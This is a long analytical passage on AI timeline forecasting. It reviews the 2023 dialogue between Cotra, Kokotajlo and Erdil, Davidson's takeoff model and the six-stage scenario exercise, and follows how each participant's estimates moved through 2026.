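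If AI takes over a fifth of research tasks and the same researchers concentrate on the rest, research goes 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. Davidson estimated a speed-up of about 1.3 times in this case, rising to 1.8 times when AI does 40% of the tasks. Faster research then produces AI that can do a larger share of later research.

Davidson kept Cotra's assumptions about how much compute AGI needs, but his median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 in her original model. Automated research explains only part of the ten-year difference, because he also allowed for larger training budgets and for developers running enormous numbers of AI copies. He thinks "slow takeoff", the usual term for Christiano's position in 2021, is a misleading name for this kind of forecast. Astral Codex Ten compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, which is gradual, continuous, fast and terrifying.

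All three participants knew the model well. Kokotajlo wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's post, and all three had commented on the report. Erdil's employer, Epoch AI, programmed the model and built a website where anyone can change its assumptions, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Erdil had also been working on newer versions. With the model as common ground, the participants mostly argued about its inputs and what it leaves out. Davidson lists two of the omissions among its limitations. The model assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, and it ignores delays between developing an AI and putting it to use.

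Kokotajlo said that his estimate of the compute needed for AGI was centred a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. He put less weight than she did on comparisons with the human brain. He also doubted the "horizon length hypothesis", the idea that AI needs far more compute to learn tasks with slow feedback, such as running a company, than tasks with fast feedback, such as balancing a broom.

In Cotra's original model, as Kokotajlo remembered it, a typical training example for a middling task might take 10,000 to a million seconds of the AI's experience. Kokotajlo thought a developer could do nearly all the training on predicting the next moment and add a small number of longer tasks at the end. He suggested 100 trillion examples of next-moment prediction and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) each. If a moment is a second long, each part comes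 to at most 10^14 seconds, so the long tasks would at most double the training compute instead of multiplying it by 10,000 or more.

By the time of the dialogue, Cotra mostly agreed with this. She now thought that language models plus a lot of tinkering was the default route to AGI, and called this the biggest change in her timelines. Kokotajlo said he had thought Davidson's speed-up from automated research was the bigger change, and she replied that the two were entangled. Longer training had seemed necessary mostly so that AI could learn very new things efficiently, an ability that matters less if the aim is just to speed up AI research.

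### Erdil's half-belief in the model

Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in thirty years, he would say Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he were sure of this, he would more or less agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If the model was wrong in important ways, he saw no other clear path from current systems to AGI, and he would expect the long wait that is normal for a technology that people think is possible but have no concrete plan to build.

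Erdil's median of 40 years therefore comes from mixing two very different forecasts. If half of his probability follows Cotra's distribution, that half alone gives him about a 25% chance of AGI within 13 years, her median. The other half must put a lot of probability on waits of a century or more. He did give a one-in-three chance to a wait of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance to more than 175.

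Cotra thought Erdil should put more than 50% on compute. Before seeing any evidence, she said, someone might have given even odds to AI getting steadily more interesting as computers grow and to it staying uninteresting however large they are, because researchers lack some deep insight. She argued that recent history strongly favours the first. Erdil agreed, but he expected more compute to make AI more interesting even in a world where it never leads to AGI. This is a good reply, because if he is right, the progress Cotra cited was likely either way and should change his view of whether scaling will lead to AGI very little.

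Cotra and Erdil also disagreed about the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yudkowsky had used in 2021 as an example of failed forecasting. Cotra thought Moravec was looking "super good", because hardly anyone else had come close to predicting when AI would start to get interesting. Erdil, who knew the prediction only second-hand, replied that if machines matched the brain near Cotra's median, the wait since 1988 would be about 49 years, not the 22 that Moravec had forecast. Both descriptions seem fair, since Moravec correctly expected computation to matter most but, if Cotra's median is right, underestimated the wait by more than a factor of two.

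Erdil's best argument was an example of his own fallibility. He had once thought evolution's computation was a solid upper limit on what AGI needs. Later he noticed that observers will always find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however lucky that was, so the computation evolution used on Earth might understate the amount usually needed. The correction turned out not to matter when he worked through it, but he had missed it at first and thought he could easily be missing something else. He said he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs.

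### Learning new things

Cotra expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did mainly because she thought models were weak at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new skill from the prompt without further training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had impressed people by translating English into French after a few examples. Cotra had thought this was one of the weakest claims made for it, because the model already knew both languages and learned from the examples only that the task was translation. GPT-4 seemed able to learn the rules of new party games, though it may have already seen them in training. She still thought it was far below human level at in-context learning, and that this weakness was related to AI agents' failure at tasks like setting up a Bitcoin wallet in METR's tests.

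Cotra compared language models with people, whose brains evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah but can also run companies. The models could already generalize further than sceptics had expected in 2020, but they had nothing like this ability to transfer skills. She was unsure whether they would gain it within a decade, and leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

Cotra did not think this would prevent transformative AI. Models learn a vast amount of human knowledge in training, which she called their ancestral memory, and developers can prompt the models to write down lessons and look them up later. She expected the first AI that could replace an OpenAI engineer to write code by instinct, as a grizzly bear catches salmon, and to be bad at learning anything unfamiliar. It would have many small gaps, and filling them would take larger models, more work, or both.

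Kokotajlo accepted that models might be worse than people at learning from a few examples, but doubted this would matter much for AI research. He did not believe it would take ten years and 10,000 times as much training computation to get from GPT-4, which was already good at coding, to something like a remote OpenAI engineer who thinks ten times as fast as a person. Cotra answered that a 10,000-fold increase was less than two generations of GPT and seemed about right to her, because since 2020 she had consistently overestimated how well impressive lab results would turn into economic value.

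Transfer mattered even more to Erdil, who expected the systems of the 2030s to be very good at some things and to fail bizarrely at others. He cited a report that GPT-4 couldn't play tic-tac-toe, although its training data might well contain the full solution. Habryka suggested that the game was hard only because the model had to read the board as a line of text. Erdil had seen a claim on Twitter that GPT-4 with vision failed too, but he hadn't checked it. He called this evidence anecdotal.

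The participants found a test that could change Erdil's forecast. In it, a developer trains an AI to learn new video games, using only platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. The AI then plays its first shooting game. Erdil said that if he saw an AI become decent at that game in 2025, after the equivalent of an hour's play, he would probably move substantially towards the others' dates.

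The arrival of human-like transfer is close to a real crux, but nobody gave a probability for it. Cotra thought it probably would not arrive even within a decade, and Erdil did not expect much progress on it in the next few years. By the averaging rule for cruxes, they should expect to learn only a little from its absence in 2025.

### Robustness

Cotra's other technical worry was that models behave erratically when given strange or deliberately misleading inputs. She compared this to self-driving cars. Five or ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare or hostile situations, but developers had needed considerably larger vision systems and a lot more tinkering before the cars even began to be viable.

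Kokotajlo replied that AI systems only need to notice and recover from their mistakes often enough for a large group of AI agents working in parallel to keep making progress. He also thought robustness was improving, and asked whether Cotra had a trend showing that it would still be bad in 2030.

Cotra didn't have one. She agreed that AI developers would cope with errors rather than eliminate them, so the question was whether this would take more than four years. She added that, because the period was so short, uncertainty about robustness, in-context learning or the work of building products could really only push the date later.

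Erdil asked why the same argument didn't apply to twenty years. Cotra said that it wouldn't be crazy to think it did, but that there are many more examples of large, difficult, society-wide changes taking 20 years than 4. Her doubts moved her median later because each was about whether something that looks sufficient might not be. Doubts that could make the date either earlier or later, such as how many better algorithms remain to be found, would not have this effect.

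### The work of making things useful

Cotra said that 2023 had brought the kind of products she had expected in 2021, and she attributed the delay to the tedious work of making a technology reliable and useful, which the participants called "schlep". She suspected Kokotajlo of assuming that if he could see how something would be done, it must be only a few years away. She noted that Carl Shulman, whose views she trusted most because he had been right most often when he disagreed with her, had longer timelines than Kokotajlo.

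Kokotajlo admitted he had been wrong to assume that if there was a fastest way to AGI, at least one company would pursue it eagerly. He now thought the bottleneck for the next five years might well be schlep and conviction within the labs, not compute. But he thought this added a few years and did not much change how capable the models would need to be.

He also thought that schlep would delay ordinary businesses more than the labs. He argued that an AI company can use an imperfect AI engineer internally long before it can sell one to the public, and that by the time AI is good enough to work as an engineer, much of the schlep will be automatable. In support, he claimed that if AI progress stopped immediately, people building applications with existing models would still make AI worth orders of magnitude more by 2030. One objection was that growing from $1 billion a year to $100 billion is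 easier than growing from $100 billion to $10 trillion, and that doubling the speed of AI research is more like the harder step. In reply, he lowered his estimate to a hundredfold at most, but maintained that doubling the speed of research was easy while so many simple improvements remained.

Habryka asked why fast AI engineers would help much if most progress comes from training with more compute, since they don't build chip factories. Erdil estimated that better algorithms had been doubling effective compute about once a year, significantly slower than the growth in compute itself, and Kokotajlo and Cotra endorsed this. Kokotajlo later said that algorithms and compute had each contributed roughly half of the progress, which doesn't quite fit with Erdil's estimate.

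The difference doesn't matter much for his argument. Suppose AI engineers speed up algorithmic progress from one doubling a year to ten but don't affect the supply of chips. If compute doubles once a year, total progress rises from 2 doublings a year to 11. If compute doubles three times a year, total progress rises from 4 to 13, which is still more than triple.

The weak point in Kokotajlo's argument is his claim that the AI engineers he had in mind could make OpenAI's research go about ten times faster. Cotra thought that a system that seemed at first to do an OpenAI engineer's work would not speed research up that much, because "10x is a lot". She expected the tenfold speed-up to come later, after the company had reorganized its work around the systems and the systems had improved themselves. Kokotajlo added that he would have agreed with the objection about compute if he still thought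 AGI needed a model as large as the human brain, because AI engineers would then use up the easy improvements and have to wait for bigger computers.

They also touched on deliberate delay. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would slow AI by no more than a year, though he hoped for several years. Cotra allowed for the usual friction around any important technology, such as regulation and companies' fear of bad publicity. Erdil was less concerned with any particular source of delay than with how many he might not have thought of.

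### The compute overhang

In 2023 there was a compute overhang, meaning that developers could scale up training quickly just by spending more on existing chips. Cotra said that companies had been spending amounts on AI training that were small for them. She expected the largest training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, growth would require building new data centres, chip factories and more of the machines that equip those factories, which is much harder to speed up by spending more.

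Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace 99% of remote workers before this point. Kokotajlo thought this was more likely than not.

Using his simplest model, Davidson estimated that effective compute would grow by about 0.7 factors of ten a year at first, and by about 0.4 once developers could no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips used in a single training run. Suppose the fast period lasts four years. If AGI needs 2.8 factors of ten more effective compute than today's models, it arrives in four years, which is Kokotajlo's median. If it needs another three factors of ten, the extra compute takes 7.5 years at the slower rate, for a total of 11.5 years, close to Cotra's 13. At the faster rate, the extra compute would take only about 4.3 years.

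This calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores any help from AI with research, but it suggests that the nine-year gap between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's timelines might come mostly from their estimates of what AGI needs, which differ by a few factors of ten, with the end of the overhang widening the gap. Habryka made a similar point during the dialogue. Timelines are short or long depending on whether people think the existing chips and money are enough, and few dates in between seem likely to anyone, so the graphs might exaggerate the disagreement.

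Kokotajlo acknowledged that they disagreed about whether the overhang would be enough, but he did not regard this as a separate crux because it depended on questions they had already discussed. Cotra thought that a disagreement between 25% and 50% was hard to argue about at all, because a single bit of evidence that only one person had seen could explain it. Moving from 25% to 50% takes evidence that is three times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false, or about 1.6 bits, which is still very little evidence.

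### Adding delay or multiplying it

Cotra thought that Kokotajlo's dates left little room for Hofstadter's law, which holds that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Erdil said he had the same disagreement with Cotra. Kokotajlo suggested that the other two used the law to multiply a forecast, while he would just add about three years. He was told that they did, and that adding a fixed number of years seemed a bad method unless something about the subject justified it.

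Kokotajlo used Hofstadter's law to multiply the wait only in scenarios where AGI comes very soon. He thought the law describes the planning fallacy, which affects people who forecast by imagining a series of steps, and does not apply to people who extrapolate trends. Nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for unexpected problems. He thought the early scenarios depend on imagined steps and the later ones look more like extrapolated trends. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, two years away, and had doubled the wait to get 2027. He was willing to add a few more years, but not 15.

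The argument is sound for the trend in compute, but it doesn't apply to the amount of compute that AGI needs, because no trend shows that amount. Kokotajlo had estimated it largely by imagining what developers would do with language models, the kind of reasoning he thought the planning fallacy affects. His reply works better against a critic who wants to slow down the growth of compute than against Erdil, who doubts that this growth will lead to AGI by itself.

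### Erdil's median world

Kokotajlo asked what a world with steady progress and no AGI by 2035 would look like, and Erdil described his median world. Training runs would grow to between 10^28 and 10^30 operations in five to ten years, after which a limited chip supply would make further growth difficult. AI might win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in five years. In ten years, a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year. The AI industry would then be valuable without transforming the economy, much like today's technology industry.

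Erdil expected AI to help engineers in that world without replacing them. The systems might lose track of long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complicated code that runs slowly, or have poor instincts about which research directions were promising. He didn't think an AI system of 2030 could manage an AI company, even if the company deliberately put it in charge. He also expected adoption to be slow, and thought that even perfect digital copies of a productive person would take a few years, possibly a decade, to transform the economy.

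Kokotajlo replied that current systems had all of these weaknesses, but that the weaknesses would shrink rapidly over the next few years. He also thought they wouldn't hold research back much, because an AI with no research taste could still do the engineering. He asked why the "boring process of engineering" that Erdil expected after 2030 should take thirty years rather than three or three hundred. Erdil said he was essentially stating the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition, but he found it hard to believe that three hundred years of better hardware and software wouldn't be enough.

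It is hard to build a crux around this kind of intuition. Cotra, whose view fell between the other two, found both Kokotajlo's and Erdil's median worlds plausible. She gave a 25% probability to events moving at least as fast as in Kokotajlo's and 15% to events moving at least as slowly as in Erdil's.

### The scenario exercise

Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in six stages that led to superintelligent AGI in the third quarter of 2026, about a year before his median. He asked what probability each participant would give to AGI by 2027 if they had seen events reach each stage. Stage 0 was the time of the dialogue.

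| Stage | What has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 (early 2024) | A lab releases a better model than GPT-4, which can read a screen, type and click | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 (mid-2024) | Developers train it into a general assistant that works in the background, and it becomes as popular as ChatGPT | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 (early 2025) | A larger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
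| 4 (mid-2025) | A model keeps learning from customers' tasks, millions treat it as a coworker, and AI researchers say they are twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 (early 2026) | The next version largely automates AI research at its developer, while humans watch and make suggestions | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 (mid-2026) | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are easier to compare as odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that measures how strongly they think it supports the claim. For example, when Erdil goes from 30% to 95%, his odds rise from 0.43 to 19, a factor of about 44.

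| Step | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 to 4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 to 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 44 |

Up to stage 4, the three would update by similar amounts on the same events. Their odds would rise by a total factor of 9 for Kokotajlo, 12 for Cotra and 7 for Erdil, so their different starting points would account for most of the remaining disagreement. The four stages, which cover a year and a half of fast AI progress much as Kokotajlo imagined it, would narrow the gap between Cotra and Kokotajlo from 30 percentage points to 15 but widen the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil from 44 points to 60.

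Erdil's starting figure of 6% is a little lower than his earlier statements imply. He had given the compute-centric model a 50% chance of being right and said that if it was, he would roughly agree with Cotra. That would put him at about 10%, half of Cotra's 20%. But his earlier statements were about remote jobs, while the scenario was about AGI, and everyone was answering quickly.

Then, at stage 5, he jumped to 95%. This surprised at least one of the others, who had expected someone with a forecast of several decades to think automated research would still take about a decade to reach AGI.

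Erdil said his answer depended on one phrase in Kokotajlo's description, "it's basically doing all the work by itself". He had taken this to mean that the AI did nearly all the work of running an AI company, and he could hardly imagine an AI that did so without being AGI. The others had taken it to mean that the AI did the machine-learning research while humans acted as managers. On that reading, Erdil said, his estimate would be far below 95%, and might be only slightly higher than at stage 4, or no higher.

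The factor of 44 therefore came from one ambiguous sentence, and would have been close to 1 on the other reading. On Erdil's reading, all three would have been within eight points of each other at stage 5, whereas on the other reading Erdil might have stayed near 30% while Cotra was at 87% and Kokotajlo at 95%.

Until the last part of the conversation, the ambiguity hid what was probably the most important disagreement between Erdil and the other two. Kokotajlo and Cotra thought that once AI could automate AI research, AGI would soon follow. Erdil thought that a system might automate the research and still be unable to do the other work of an AI company, let alone the work of the rest of the economy.

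Stage 3 had a similar problem. Someone with Erdil's views should want to know how the developers had trained the model to play games, since success shows little transfer if the model has practised on similar ones. Erdil had assumed that the games would be mostly like ones it had already seen, so he counted stage 3 as only mild evidence. He warned that the scenarios were vague enough that it would be tricky to decide whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought the exercise worthwhile because they could compare the scenario with events over the next three years.

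### What the participants agreed on

All three approved Habryka's closing summary. Kokotajlo and Cotra thought the most plausible outcome was AI that would match or exceed people at machine-learning engineering but be worse at learning new things. They disagreed about how quickly such AI would speed up research. Erdil expected AI to have a large effect on the economy, but thought its deficiencies might well last long enough to keep it from fully automating AI research or greatly speeding up progress in chips.

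The closing summary treated transfer learning as the main crux. Seeing it would move Erdil towards Cotra's timelines and Cotra towards Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux, because he expected AGI soon with or without it. Habryka wrote in his introduction that much better transfer would move all the participants substantially towards shorter timelines. The summary supports this only for Erdil and Cotra, whose forecasts could lengthen or shorten depending on the evidence about transfer.

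Habryka thought the scenario exercise was worth repeating in a better form. It had been hard to give probabilities in the time available. He wanted several participants to each write a concrete sequence of events and then forecast how they would react to the others' sequences.

That would correct an imbalance in the original exercise. AGI came quickly in the only scenario, and nobody said what they would think if its stages failed to arrive, which matters just as much. Suppose Kokotajlo had given a 40% chance to reaching stage 4 on time. His 90% for AGI by 2027 in that case would then imply 23% if stage 4 had not arrived, because 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 23% is about 50%, his overall estimate. A scenario written by Erdil, in which AI companies grow rich but their systems keep failing at unfamiliar work, would have shown whether Kokotajlo would lower his estimate that far.

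## How the three participants' estimates moved after the 2023 dialogue

The dialogue came up in LessWrong's annual review of older posts at the end of 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote that most of the disagreements in Habryka's transcript persisted, and asked how the participants' views had changed. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil replied in the first months of 2025, and newer dates for each appeared in 2026. The milestones changed between estimates, so the table lists the milestone for each date.

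| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Nov 2023 | AI could replace 99% of remote workers | 2036 |
| Cotra | Early 2025 | The same | About 2031 (implied) |
| Cotra | 2026 | AI beats the best human experts at all remote tasks | Early 2030s |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2023 | AI could replace 99% of remote workers | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
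| Kokotajlo | March 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Summer 2026 | Automated Coder, at the fastest feasible pace | Slightly earlier |
| Erdil | Nov 2023 | AI could replace 99% of remote workers | 2063 |
| Erdil | 2025 | Complete automation of remote jobs | About 2055 |
| Erdil | By March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

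All three explained these changes by what AI systems and AI companies had done since the dialogue, and none credited the arguments they had heard in it.

### Cotra: agents improved twice as fast as she expected

Cotra wrote in early 2025 that her timelines were now close to Greenblatt's, or perhaps slightly longer. Greenblatt had put himself at the geometric mean of her 2023 position and Kokotajlo's. The geometric mean of 13 years and 4 years is about 7.2 years, or early 2031.

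Her main evidence came from tests she had helped to fund. Around the time of the dialogue, she launched a grant programme for benchmarks of realistic tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI agents to need two to three years to master them, since models had taken about two and a half years to master the MATH benchmark. She thought that by the end of 2024 agents would reliably handle half-hour tasks and struggle with anything over an hour. Instead, they were already completing self-contained programming tasks that take experts several hours, and she now expected them to master the benchmarks in a year to a year and a half.

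If progress is twice as fast as expected and stays that way, the remaining time halves. In January 2025, Cotra's old median was almost 12 years away. Half of that gives late 2030, nearly the same date as the one from the comparison with Greenblatt.

One commenter disputed the evidence, pointing out that in a government test of OpenAI's o1, the models had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that had taken people more than 40 minutes in the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Another replied that Cybench's times come from the fastest professional teams in competitions, so an ordinary professional would probably need much longer. The dispute affects estimates of how long a task agents could do in 2024, but it matters less to Cotra's argument, which is about how quickly that length was growing.

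Cotra also described evidence for longer timelines. She had expected AI agents to book her flights and do simple shopping by then, and to do so before they could handle programming tasks of an hour or more, but they were still useless to her. She wrote that if she had seen both faster benchmark progress and working assistants, her timelines would match Kokotajlo's. He replied that he had never expected useful assistants until a year or two before superintelligence, so he learned little from their absence. Many of FRI's cruxes in 2023 were similarly uninformative.

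In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. This is a harder milestone than the one in the 2023 dialogue, replacing 99% of remote workers, because AI would have to beat the best virologists and software engineers as well as ordinary employees. She must therefore expect AI to reach the 2023 milestone at least as early.

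She also described a conference panel at which the moderator asked whether AI would more likely than not be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Seven or eight of about ten panelists raised their hands, but Cotra did not, because her timelines were somewhat longer. Most of the panel then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about the contradiction, some retreated to saying that AGI more or less existed already. Cotra expected much larger changes than they did, despite her longer timelines.

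### Kokotajlo: later, then earlier again

Kokotajlo wrote in early 2025 that his views had not changed much. Agents had improved faster than he expected on important benchmarks, such as METR's tests of AI research skills, but companies had been slower to release much larger models, apparently because training data was running short sooner than he had expected. He kept 2027 as his median year for AGI.

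His estimates then moved later. *AI 2027*, the scenario he and several colleagues published in April 2025, takes its name from his earlier median, but while they were writing it he already thought 2027 was somewhat too early. Around the end of 2025, his median for the "Automated Coder" milestone was late 2029. AI reaches that milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

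An AI could meet that standard and still be poor at most other office work, so his date for replacing remote workers must have been at least as late. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was 2030. Replacing 99% of remote workers lies between these two milestones in difficulty, so his original forecast had moved about three years later in a little over two years. Part of this shift occurred because he had put a good deal of probability on dates that passed without AGI.

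The forecasts moved earlier again in the spring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, puts his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028, more than a year earlier than his estimate three months before. The group's reasons included switching to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements. His forecast is therefore quite sensitive to how he uses that one benchmark.

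The group was uneasy about this too, since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version assumes that the uplift above 1 grows exponentially, so the wait is

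T = d × log₂((u₁ − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

where u₀ is today's uplift, u₁ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for today, 20 for the Automated Coder, and five months for the doubling time. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028.

The weak point in Kokotajlo's forecast is the estimate of today's uplift, or how much AI currently helps programmers. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey, and the group derived a doubling time of about three and a half months from such surveys after correcting for an unusually strong model. With those figures, the Automated Coder would be nine months away. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats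 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and with his other estimates it gives a wait of 44 months, until the spring of 2030. His forecast is sensible for someone who trusts neither extreme, but better measurements of today's uplift could easily move it by a year or two.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results first. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person supplied the inputs and all three methods share one model of how computing power and software will improve. The group also acknowledges that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views.

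As another check, the group compares events with *AI 2027* and estimates that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it includes and how it combines them. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Because of this comparison, Kokotajlo set his final forecast one month earlier than the model's.

The project's later Q3.5 update gives 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, the same year Kokotajlo first gave for remote work in general. The update also assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress. This condition is new. Since the summer, the group has forecast AI development at the fastest technically feasible pace, whereas it had previously been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Kokotajlo had assumed in 2023 that any slowdown would last no more than a year, so the new condition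 probably explains little of the change in his dates. But a reader who expects governments to intervene would now need to add the delay separately.

### Erdil: faster revenue, but the same missing abilities

Erdil also replied under Habryka's transcript, saying he would now put the complete automation of remote jobs 30 years away instead of 40. He thought events had mostly moved faster than he had expected, and the growth of AI companies' revenue had impressed him most.

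Revenue and mathematical ability had advanced two or three times as fast as he had forecast, but he did not cut his estimate by the same factor. He still thought progress was roughly on trend in the abilities he considered missing, which were staying coherent over long tasks, acting independently, and planning. These had mattered most to his long timelines.

If Erdil had halved his remaining wait, as Cotra had in effect done, his median would have moved from 2063 to about 2044. By March 2026, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, was citing Erdil's median as 2045. Erdil gave his reasons for that date mostly in the podcast debates of 2025.

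In 2023, Erdil's median scenario had a leading AI company earning $30 billion a year within ten years. If such a company was earning about $1 billion in 2023, that implied growth of about 40% a year. Greenblatt noted in early 2025 that revenue was roughly tripling every year and that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024, so the trend would reach $30 billion in 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic had passed twice Erdil's figure by the end of July. That number annualizes recent sales and comes from an unnamed source, but even half of it would exceed $30 billion, about seven years earlier than Erdil expected.

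Erdil also said AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and it did in 20 months. In 2026 he wrote that his forecasts of the median world had been "consistently too bearish" because he was hedging against the possibility that scaling would hit a bottleneck. He thought events since the dialogue matched the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in late 2023. A well-calibrated forecaster should see progress at least that fast one time in four or five, so this is a moderate surprise by his own account and doesn't refute his model.

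His central claim was that systems in the early 2030s would still be unable to replace most workers, including engineers. Fast revenue growth doesn't contradict this, since technology companies already earn hundreds of billions of dollars without replacing most workers. The growth shows that his schedule was wrong, but the claim hasn't been tested, and most of it can't be until 2030 or later.

The Automated Coder would be a good early test. Kokotajlo expects it in 2028, while Erdil's claim about engineers implies that it won't exist in 2030. If it arrives in 2028, Erdil will have been wrong about the profession in which AI has advanced fastest, though he could still be right about most other jobs. AI might also meet the standard just by being fast and cheap while still failing at some of what engineers do, in which case both men could claim to be right.

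### The bet about Kokotajlo's experiments

Kokotajlo and Erdil had already come up with what Kokotajlo called "a possible bet" over dinner after the dialogue. Kokotajlo is a philosopher by training and doesn't write code, but he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. With some engineers working for him, he could get them built and run. The bet was about when AI assistants could replace those engineers, writing and debugging the code while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results.

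Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position if it happened within 4 years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it didn't. Kokotajlo posted these terms as his summary of the conversation and asked Erdil to confirm them. The terms included no money or exact probabilities.

This is a much better test than the Olympiad bet. Suppose Kokotajlo's "probably" meant 60% and Erdil gave a 10% chance of the event within the four years. Under the same scoring, Kokotajlo would gain log₂(0.6/0.1), or about 2.6 bits, if the event happened in that time, and Erdil would gain log₂(0.9/0.4), or about 1.2 bits, if it didn't. Christiano and Yudkowsky could gain at most one bit from the Olympiad bet. Kokotajlo and Erdil also agreed beforehand on what each result would mean, which few of the forecasters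 in the 2023 collaboration did.

The bet is loosely worded, though. Kokotajlo would judge the result himself, on experiments he chose, and "most of these ideas" could cover anything from an afternoon's work to a month's. The four years end around the end of 2027 if counted from the dialogue. That is before his current median for the Automated Coder, but he could still win, because running one researcher's experiments is easier than replacing all of a company's engineers. When the two men discussed the dialogue again in 2026, neither mentioned the bet.

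### The six stages, two years on

In their 2026 discussion of the six-stage scenario, Kokotajlo first wrote that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months behind schedule. In that stage, millions of people treat AI as a coworker. He noted that one element was still missing, since the models do not keep learning as they work, although companies update them about once a month.

In 2023, each of the three participants said what probability they would give AGI at stage 4. A reader thought that all three now gave lower probabilities than they had predicted. This is true of Kokotajlo, who had said 90% but in March 2026 gave a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything by 2028.

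There are several possible explanations. The reader doubted that stage 4 had arrived, since people who don't write code rarely trust AI with their work or errands. Kokotajlo agreed that stage 3 was arguably a better description, though he thought the world was closer to stage 4. Erdil no longer remembered how he had interpreted stage 4, but suspected he had imagined something more impressive. He had warned in 2023 that the stages were too vague to judge, and noted that this prediction, at least, had come true. Reaching stage 4 a year late also leaves much less time before the end of 2027.

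Another comment in the exchange suggested that the scenario fits well if every wait is 1.7 times as long. That puts popular agents in the second quarter of 2025 and stage 3 at the end of that year, with stage 4 due at the end of 2026. If the same factor held, AI would largely automate AI research around autumn 2027, and superintelligence would follow in summer 2028. This forecast is weak because it relies on one factor fitted to two or three loosely described events and assumes that the later waits would lengthen as much as the earlier ones.

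Kokotajlo replied that the scenario had been a thought experiment and that his median in 2023 was one to two years slower. Adding one to two years to the scenario's 33 months makes it 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. Events have therefore moved at about the slow end of what he says he expected but, on the measures Erdil chose, two or three times as fast as Erdil expected.

Kokotajlo and others have repeated the exercise several times in an improved form in which participants write their own scenarios. Greenblatt thought prototyping the exercise might be the dialogue's most important effect, although he was unsure how many people had changed their minds. According to Kokotajlo, participants found the discussion less valuable than writing out their median scenario, so later versions mostly dropped the discussion. This makes sense because Erdil's 95% in the original exercise had depended on how he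 read one sentence. Writing their own scenario makes people decide what they mean, but without discussion they lose the chance to learn that someone else understood it differently.

The method predates the dialogue. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* probably grew out of a workshop at AI Impacts, a small forecasting think tank where he had worked. He describes the method as writing a detailed scenario, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it, and then adjusting the forecast based on how fast they are doing so. His group uses *AI 2027* the same way.

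### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that, given this kind of disagreement, most people should stop trying to decide whether short or long timelines are correct and instead spread their probability over a wide range of dates.

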